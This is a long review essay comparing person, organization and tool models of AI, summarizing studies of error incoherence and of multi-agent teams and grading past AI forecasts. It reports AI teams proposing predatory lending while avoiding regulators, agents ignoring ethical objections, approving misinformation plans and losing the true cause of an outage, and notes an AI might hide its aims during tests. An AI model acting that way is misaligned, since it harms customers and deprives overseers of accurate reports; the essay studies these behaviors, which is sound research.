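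People don't always do what they say they would either, so psychologists have to check whether those who call themselves outgoing on a questionnaire really are. The person model therefore allows for a gap between words and actions, but someone who uses it may expect too small a gap, because a person who refuses to help with a crime in conversation seldom helps with it an hour later at work. The organization model makes a large gap less surprising, since a company's press office can promise things its warehouse doesn't deliver. But here the same LLM answers the questionnaire and runs the agent, so the difference comes from the situation and the surrounding software, not from separate departments. The tool model leads to the most useful advice, which is to test a system in the job it will do, but it doesn't predict which way the agent will differ from the chatbot.

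The same objection applies to some of the evidence about character. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o made its choices by answering written questions, and it might have chosen differently as an agent with a real budget. Betley and colleagues relied mainly on eight questions, and admit that these may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice. Kutasov and colleagues' tests were closer to real work because the model could use tools, but the companies and engineers were fictional.

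On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model only on what to say to people with dilemmas, and this changed what it did as an agent. So words and actions can't be entirely separate, at least in that model. The owner of the vending agent could measure the connection by asking the agent how it would handle fifty refund requests, then mixing the same requests into its normal messages over the next few weeks and counting how often it did what it had said.

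## Does AI act like one mind or like an organization

People usually want much the same things from one day to the next. Organizations are less consistent. A company may advertise its concern for the environment while its transport department buys diesel trucks. Researchers have studied this kind of consistency in both single AI systems and teams of agents.

### Ranking things by intelligence and coherence

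*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists how coherent they thought various things were. Four people each listed examples from one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those six judged how well a single fixed goal could explain each entry's behavior, and how far the entry was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

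Within every category, the entries one group considered more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group considered less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein had expected this, because his "hot mess" theory holds that more intelligent things generally behave less coherently. If that is true of AI, a very capable system would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly, though it could still do a lot of damage by blundering.

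The survey had so few raters that its result is only suggestive, and they disagreed much more about coherence than about intelligence. Simple things, such as thermostats, may also seem coherent because they can do so little. Famous institutions are a special problem because an institution usually needs either clever people or good coordination to become famous. The two could therefore seem opposed among famous institutions even if they aren't in general. We also can't tell from the survey whether AI is more like a person or an organization, because the pattern was the same for people, institutions and AI models.

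### Two kinds of error

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, went on to measure how AI models behave. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

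Suppose the vending agent should order 10 cases of water, and the owner makes the same request four times:

| Cases ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 8, 16, 8, 16 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the agent behaves as if it had the wrong target. In the second, its orders average out to the right number, but no single order is right. Incoherence measures the kind of error, not its size, so an agent that orders 9, 11, 9 and 11 also has an incoherence of 1, although it is never off by more than one case.

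How predictable an agent is depends heavily on the kind of error it makes. After seeing the first agent order 12 a few times, an owner can predict its next order exactly. But no folk model would let the owner predict whether the second agent's next order will be too large or too small, so the best possible forecast only gives the right odds.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about the models' own attitudes to safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers on almost every try.

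The researchers' clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and found that attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. However, a setting that lets models reason for longer made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. So unusually long reasoning is a warning sign of inconsistency when a model produces it unprompted.

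Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest questions. On easy questions, the share of error from variance fell as models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise when bias falls faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 8 to 1 while variance falls from 8 to 4, total error drops from 16 to 5, but the share from variance rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

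The researchers saw the same thing more clearly in an artificial task. They trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the agent in the third row of the table made 16 independent orders and the owner used their average, the variance would fall from 16 to 1 and error incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2, but the order would still be two cases too large on average. A committee of copies of one model is therefore more consistent than a single copy, but just as biased. Agents often can't use this method, because they can't place 16 real orders and then cancel 15 of them.

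### What inconsistent errors reveal about aims

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AIs that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because developers trained them to.

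RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure is weak evidence of whether an AI pursues goals. A superhuman AI with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score close to 1, but that wouldn't rule out its pursuing a goal that people would hate. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that an AI hiding its aims could look friendly and inconsistent while it was being measured. A commenter pointed out that varying one's behavior is sometimes the best strategy, as with bluffing in poker.

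Another commenter defended the research, arguing that an AI that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that an AI isn't like this. That seems right for current models on ordinary tasks, but inconsistent failures are much weaker evidence about an AI that has a reason to behave differently during tests.

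One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured. They had studied whether a model makes the same errors across separate attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The team later revised its blog post to use the narrower term "error incoherence" and to say that this is inconsistently related to a model's intelligence.

For the person model, it matters whether we look at one attempt or many. An agent might spend a whole day single-mindedly pursuing some bizarre goal, then a different one when its owner runs it again. Its error incoherence would be high, but on either day the owner would predict it best by treating it as a determined person.

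*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for more of them. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers whoever was doing the reasoning, so the result might reflect the questions rather than AI. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about how the models work. It matters less to forecasters, who can treat long reasoning as a sign of unpredictable errors whatever the cause. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

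For the same reason, we can't use error incoherence to tell one mind from an organization. Orders of 6, 14, 8 and 12 could come from one absent-minded buyer or from four buyers who take turns. But Hägele and colleagues' results count against a simple use of the person model on long tasks. Someone who infers a settled aim from an agent's single strange mistake will often be wrong, because the agent's next attempt may go quite differently.

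### Teams with lower standards than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same model. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 and covered 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consulting firm had to write a proposal for a client, and each scenario was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

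In the consulting teams, agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and they communicated by email. The single agent got a list of these roles and was told to simulate a discussion among the firm's members before writing its proposal. If simulated colleagues worked like real ones, the teams and the single agent should have produced similar results.

In one scenario that Shen and colleagues report, a single AI agent and an AI organization responded very differently to a bank that wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent said that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and proposed programs to improve customers' financial health. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. It also planned how to attract as little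 attention as possible from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35.

On average, the organizations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. The researchers chose tasks in which the two conflict, so a decision that raises one score tends to lower the other, and an agent that refuses on principle gets almost nothing for business. The higher business scores therefore don't mean that the organizations were generally better at business. However, the organizations explored more widely, as one would expect from a group that can try many ideas and keep the best, and some of their runs combined high ethics scores with middling business scores.

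Refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks. When Shen and colleagues removed them, the gap shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. An LLM did the grading, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored the single agent's proposals higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the organizations' proposals 0.38.

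The agents' messages suggest two reasons for the gap. First, dividing up the work narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned only to search the web or project revenue just did those tasks. A single agent had to consider the whole proposal and almost always discussed its ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined an LLM with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capital letters, while the teams almost always relied on an LLM alone.

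Second, objections had little effect. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to those colleagues. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those willing to go along. In the news task, one agent devised a plan that maximized misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

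The shape of the organization made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions, with 3 to 16 agents and different roles and lines of communication. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most.

The choice of model mattered much more. This is how far the teams' average ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
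|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in the first two tasks and didn't change in the third. Results also varied by developer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both alone and in teams, so the gap was small. GPT-5-mini often couldn't send emails in the right format, which made its teams much less effective than a single agent. The ethics scores were based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which OpenAI doesn't use, but a scale based on OpenAI's published rules also showed a gap in only some scenarios.

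### Why the teams overlooked harm

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that better models don't reliably solve the problem, though the results for Opus 4.5 might have suggested they would. The researchers repeated the software tasks with five Claude models, using teams of one project manager and eight programmers.

In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. The instructions asked for software that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

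Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So neither a model's general ability, nor its behavior when alone, nor its gap on another task was enough to predict how a team would behave.

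Srinivasan and colleagues tested an explanation from research on people called "diffusion of responsibility", in which people are less likely to step in when others could. An LLM read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams on catching sepsis, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors.

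This is fairly strong evidence, but the LLM was shown each system's number of missed cases before it read the records, which could have influenced what it found. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring a quotation for every behavior it reported. In the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers also tried twelve ways of changing the teams. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Adding a group chat or making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. The best method was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. A similar arrangement, with an independent "ethics lead",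 worked best in the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1.

A team can also lose track of the facts. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated repair company in which five agents dealt with an outage at a medical customer. The company had helped cause the outage by delaying an approval. The finance agent mentioned "release timing" but not the decision to hold the approval, and the engineering agent worked from that version. By the sixth round, the cause had disappeared from the company's records. All five agents had received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the account. As a result, the billing system wrongly showed that the outage had ended before the customer was due a credit. A single agent in the same scenario didn't make this mistake.

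The author first tried several other scenarios, in which the teams stayed truthful, and then removed features that made honesty too easy, such as a shared document that every agent could read. The simulation shows that a team can go wrong in this way, but not how often it would happen in a real company.

### Groups of different sizes

All of these studies compared one agent with a team. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what happens as a group grows. The researchers used a naming game, which has also been run with groups of people. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five turns. No one asked the whole group to agree,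 but nearly all the groups eventually settled on one word.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and three open models on 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his", because these were likely to reveal bias. Sometimes a group strengthened the preference that its members started with. Sometimes the members had no preference, but the group nearly always chose the same word. Sometimes the group chose the word its members had initially liked less. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

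A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't reveal how it will react to other agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with no memories picks word A 60% of the time, but picks word B 80% of the time after a disagreement. In the first round, 48% of pairs will disagree, and those agents will then mostly choose B. If others follow them, the group may end up with B.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with a small group could therefore miss a bias that appears in a large one.

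The standard mathematical model of the naming game gives each agent a fixed preference. It correctly predicts that large groups will strengthen their members' initial preferences and that the outcome will become certain. But it doesn't predict that a group will create a preference or reverse one.

Flint and colleagues got better predictions by measuring how a single agent responds to each of the 1,365 memories it could have. For very large groups, they used the equation

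dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting one with memory j. The equation tracks how many agents enter and leave each state. So although the group could act against its members' first preferences, the researchers could calculate what it would do from the members' responses and the rules of the game.

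This bias isn't necessarily harmful, and "misalignment" here means only that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences. The agents were also all copies of one model and had no roles, so they resembled a crowd more than a company.

### Whether knowing about organizations would have helped

Shen and colleagues compare their results to human organizations, in which well-meaning people can do harm because information doesn't reach them or their departments have conflicting incentives. But they made the comparison after they had the results, and they say one might have expected aligned agents to reinforce each other's good behavior. Someone who knows about organizations could have predicted either outcome. Companies hire auditors because a second person often catches what the first one missed, yet after a disaster it may turn out that everyone thought somebody else was checking.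 We can't tell from the analogy which of these to expect from a particular AI team.

Srinivasan and colleagues provide better evidence for the organization model, because they took an idea from research on people and tested it with measurements that could have contradicted it. The idea also fits their finding that putting one agent in charge works better than making everyone responsible. However, they tried twelve changes and don't say they had predicted which would work. And no one could have predicted from what is known about human organizations that Mythos Preview teams would do so badly with sepsis and so well with news.

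Another explanation comes from the tool model. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one part of a program will write that part. Srinivasan and colleagues and the repair company study both suggest this contributes to the problem. It can't be the whole explanation, since agents still overlooked harm when their instructions made each of them responsible for the whole system. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving a lone agent one programmer's narrow task and telling it that it has no colleagues. If it still ignores the missed sepsis cases, narrow instructions are probably the cause. If it steps in, the presence of other agents matters.

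The person model did worst with teams of Opus 4.1. An observer who had seen one agent refuse to help with predatory lending would have expected a team of such agents to refuse too. In Flint and colleagues' game, researchers could measure every possible response instead of relying on analogies, but real teams face far too many situations for that. If the vending business has one agent for customers and another for prices, the owner can use the organization model to decide what to check, such as whether complaints about unfair prices reach the agent that sets them, but the model is much less help in predicting whether they will.

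## How forecasts based on each model have fared

A forecast is evidence for or against an everyday model only if it has a date, other people can check it, and its author gave the model as the reason for it. Without a date, people can remember their forecasts as better than they were. Without the reason, a forecast may come true because of something unrelated to the model. If an owner thinks of the vending agent as an eager young shopkeeper but predicts higher sales because a school is opening next door, higher sales won't show that the agent is like a shopkeeper.

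Few well-known forecasts about AI meet all three conditions. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, many people in his field would have said there would be plenty of warning signs before AI could take over the world. Agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major problems in mathematics. Aaronson thinks all this has now happened. But he wrote the list in September 2026, after the events, so it isn't a forecast recorded in advance.

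### Tools that became agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a small organization that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute assumed an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent, acting in the world to achieve some goal. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

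Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can ask for another, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act.

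Karnofsky reasoned that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, even as it overtook people in one area after another. So his forecast rests on the tool model, and we know when he made it. It's harder to check, though, because he set no deadline and didn't rule out that somebody would build agents. He thought anyone who sought power by letting an AGI act would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that people should make very sure a computer will be helpful before letting it act.

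For about a decade, this described most AI well. Search engines, translation programs and the first version of ChatGPT gave answers and left people to act on them. Karnofsky was also largely right that working out what to do can be separated from doing it, since the same LLM can answer questions in a chat window or run a shop, depending on its scaffolding. But that also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because once a program can write out the best command, a little extra software can run it.

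In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which has been online since at least 2017, the writer Gwern Branwen expected that agents would "systematically be preferred over Tool AIs unless they're considerably worse".

The first is that people are slow. If a person has to approve every action, then however fast the AI becomes,

greatest possible speedup = 1 / (share of the time that the person takes)

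If the owner's checks take half the time needed to place an order, a faster vending agent can at most double the number of orders. As the agent gets better, the owner gains more by not checking. Gwern gives the example of chess teams that paired a person with a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, the human players mainly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as a misclick.

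The second reason is that being able to act makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. It can also only answer questions, as a tool does, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

Gwern's economic argument has held up well. Companies did build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the obvious explanation that users want them and that selling them makes business sense. His argument about intelligence is harder to judge. LLMs learned a great deal by predicting text, without taking any actions. Gwern writes that he considered the possibility of a tool doing dangerous planning of its own mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict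 text. That remark shows that he has revised the essay since 2017, so it's hard to tell which parts were forecasts and which he added later.

Karnofsky's default picture was less accurate than Gwern's reply, but this doesn't support the person model or the organization model. Gwern argued from what buyers want and what helps a program learn. He applied the same economic argument to military drones and stock-trading software, which hardly anyone thinks of as people or companies.

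Karnofsky also made one numerical forecast, about the Singularity Institute's distinction between "Friendly" goals, which are reasonably in harmony with what humans want, and "Unfriendly" ones. He gave a probability of over 90% that this distinction would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. One of his reasons was that ordinary tools might change the world beyond recognition first. Another was that programmers rarely separate intelligence from friendliness, and judge a program like Siri by how helpful it is. The second reason has some support, because developers do train assistants to be capable and well-behaved at the same time. But whether an AI's aims match what people want is now a central question for the companies that build it. If we settled the forecast today, a probability of 90% would get a very bad Brier score of 0.81. Karnofsky was talking about "the relevant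 future", though, which he could say hasn't arrived yet.

The tool model's best success concerns the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology and would affect society slowly, as electricity and other earlier inventions did. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, confirms that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, but he adds that he and most other forecasters had expected this too. Many of them surely didn't think of AI as a tool, so the forecast's success can't show that one folk model is better than another.

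### Services and corporations

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler forecast that advanced AI would take the form of a growing collection of services. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system rewriting itself. The collection as a whole could then do almost anything, though no single service could.

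This applies the organization model to the whole field of AI. Drexler didn't claim agents would be harmless or that nobody would build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

Drexler's forecast has a date and a clear reason but no deadline, so we can only ask whether events have moved in its direction. In one way they have, because the AI agents that found better training methods than 28 experienced researchers were providing the kind of research service he had in mind, and people gave them a limited task.

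But he expected the services to be more specialized than they turned out to be. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that one model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI did not need separate services for geometry and number theory. This matters for prediction because a weakness in a general model may show up in everything built on it, whereas a buyer can replace one bad service in a collection.

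A single success is also weak evidence about how large an organization AI needs to do great mathematics. OpenAI had used a swarm of 10,000 agents for an earlier mathematical result, but the October solutions took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues say rules out swarms of that size.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, used the comparison with organizations to challenge a standard argument for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. The argument is that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will probably differ from what people want, and the systems will be powerful enough to get their way. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) applies the same argument to corporations, which also pursue goals somewhat different from everyone else's and can do things far beyond any individual. But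 people manage to live with corporations, and many are glad that they exist. Grace thinks people can keep the problems that corporations cause under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". So the standard argument must be missing a step that explains why AI would be more dangerous than a corporation.

Several differences between corporations and AI could supply the missing step. Corporations are made of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Large companies find it hard to keep a conspiracy secret, while copies of one AI might find it much easier. Yudkowsky would add that a company is seldom much cleverer than its cleverest employee. However, the AI teams described earlier coordinated poorly, and some of their members objected to unethical plans, though their colleagues often ignored them. The comparison with corporations is therefore better than it might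 first seem, but not very reassuring.

Grace's argument doesn't work well as a forecast because it has no deadline. The years since 2022 also provide little evidence for or against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her supporters gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and her critics gave it 5%. The probability of four years without a catastrophe would be 0.999⁴, or 99.6%, on the first view and 0.95⁴, or 81%, on the second. That favors Grace's supporters, but only by a factor of about 1.2. Even that factor is too high, because most of her critics were worried about AI systems much more powerful than those of 2022 and would also have given a low probability of catastrophe in these years.

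### Exam passes and childish mistakes

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He reasoned that AI would get "a lot more experience", as one might when comparing two doctors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong about jobs.

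This mistake is easy to make with the person model, because a person who could read scans better than a radiologist would probably be a doctor, who could also talk to patients and advise surgeons. An AI can read scans very well without being able to do the rest of the job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also described AI as a new employee when he wrote that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts that forecast as a miss too, although Altman's words show how he described AI, not necessarily why he expected it to succeed.

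In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, partly because of GPT-4's exam results. He found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He based this forecast mainly on the growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and used the school ages to show how much difference these had made. If the forecast turns out to be right, it will mostly be evidence for extrapolating from that trend rather than for comparing AI to a growing child.

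Other people have taken childish mistakes as evidence that AI can't do much. A speaker in CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. The chatbot goes first and picks "rock", the speaker answers "paper", and the chatbot congratulates the speaker on winning. When asked how the speaker won every round, it says something about reading robot minds. The speaker concludes that such systems can't see outside the box they are in, and uses the example in debates with people who expect AI to revolutionize the economy. This isn't a dated forecast, but if childish mistakes were a good sign that an AI can't do much, chatbots that made them should have stayed bad at other things people find hard.

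AI models have become much better at mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models. In all, djbinder writes, AI systems or people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

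OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the company's October release and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues note that the list includes 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as most important, and that only 21% of the results are counterexamples. The mathematician Tim Santens says in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of these results was "complete science fiction".

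Someone who thought of AI as a person would have struggled to forecast either half of this history. A child who can't multiply won't be proving theorems any time soon. A student who wins an Olympiad medal might become a great mathematician, but only after years of study, and AI went from the medal to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months. The exam pass was still a much better guide than the childish mistake. A medal is also weaker evidence of an AI's other abilities than of a student's; the best models, for example, still sometimes miscount objects in a picture.

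Todd made a forecast that comes closer to meeting the three conditions. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This gap is common in people, as many students do brilliantly in exams but never produce original research. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.93², or 0.86, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have got. The result counts against the person model only if Todd was thinking of people, and he doesn't say that he was.

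The person model has done better at predicting what AI chooses. Kutasov and colleagues correctly expected that documents about Claude's character would help, but their prediction doesn't count under the rule because they reported it only alongside the result.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Whatever they compared AI to, most forecasters were too slow. In October 2026, Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, against what had happened:

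| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
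| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

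AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict this. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses, all of them too optimistic. The only hit was a forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the site grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", and three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Such a list will include many people who expected a lot, while Todd's evidence includes large groups who all answered the same questions, whatever they expected.

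Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters and AI researchers, but nobody asked them whether they thought of AI as a person, an organization or a tool, so we can't infer from their scores that any of these folk models caused their errors. Some of the reasons Todd gives for his own mistakes are unrelated to folk models. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and he doesn't mention changing his folk model of AI.

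*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, also has a good record that doesn't depend on a folk model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Most of its other predictions were on pace. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, though it was too low on revenue. *AI 2027* compares one of its AI agents to a "scatterbrained employee" but also warns that the agent's skills are very different from a human's. The comparison makes the scenario easier to picture, but the timing came mainly from estimates of computing power and of how much AI would speed up AI research.

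### Which harms each model brings to notice

A folk model can also affect which dangers people think to forecast. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collected 55 comparisons for AI from policy debates and listed what each leads policymakers to emphasize. Maas thinks a metaphor can't, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. But people who rely on only one may fail to prepare for a harm that another would have suggested.

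The effect may be modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "beast" version were more likely to recommend tougher policing, while those who read the "virus" version put more emphasis on policies like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred tougher policing.

The three folk models compare roughly as follows:

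| Folk model | Harms it brings to notice | Harms it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Deception, users who trust the AI too much, mistreatment of the AI itself | Harm that comes from the maker's incentives or from faults without any motive |
| Organization | Aims that differ from the owner's, poor oversight, power shifting away from people | Harm that one agent can do alone, before any committee could meet |
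| Tool | Unreliable work, misuse, defects in a finished product | Harm done in pursuit of a goal, or before the product is on sale |

The middle column mostly follows Maas's list. Comparing AI to a mind raises questions of consciousness and psychology, and comparing it to a companion raises questions of trust and deception. Bureaucracies suggest problems of bias and control, and tools suggest problems of reliability and engineering. The last column mostly lists what these comparisons leave out, though Maas does directly make one of its points, that treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise during development.

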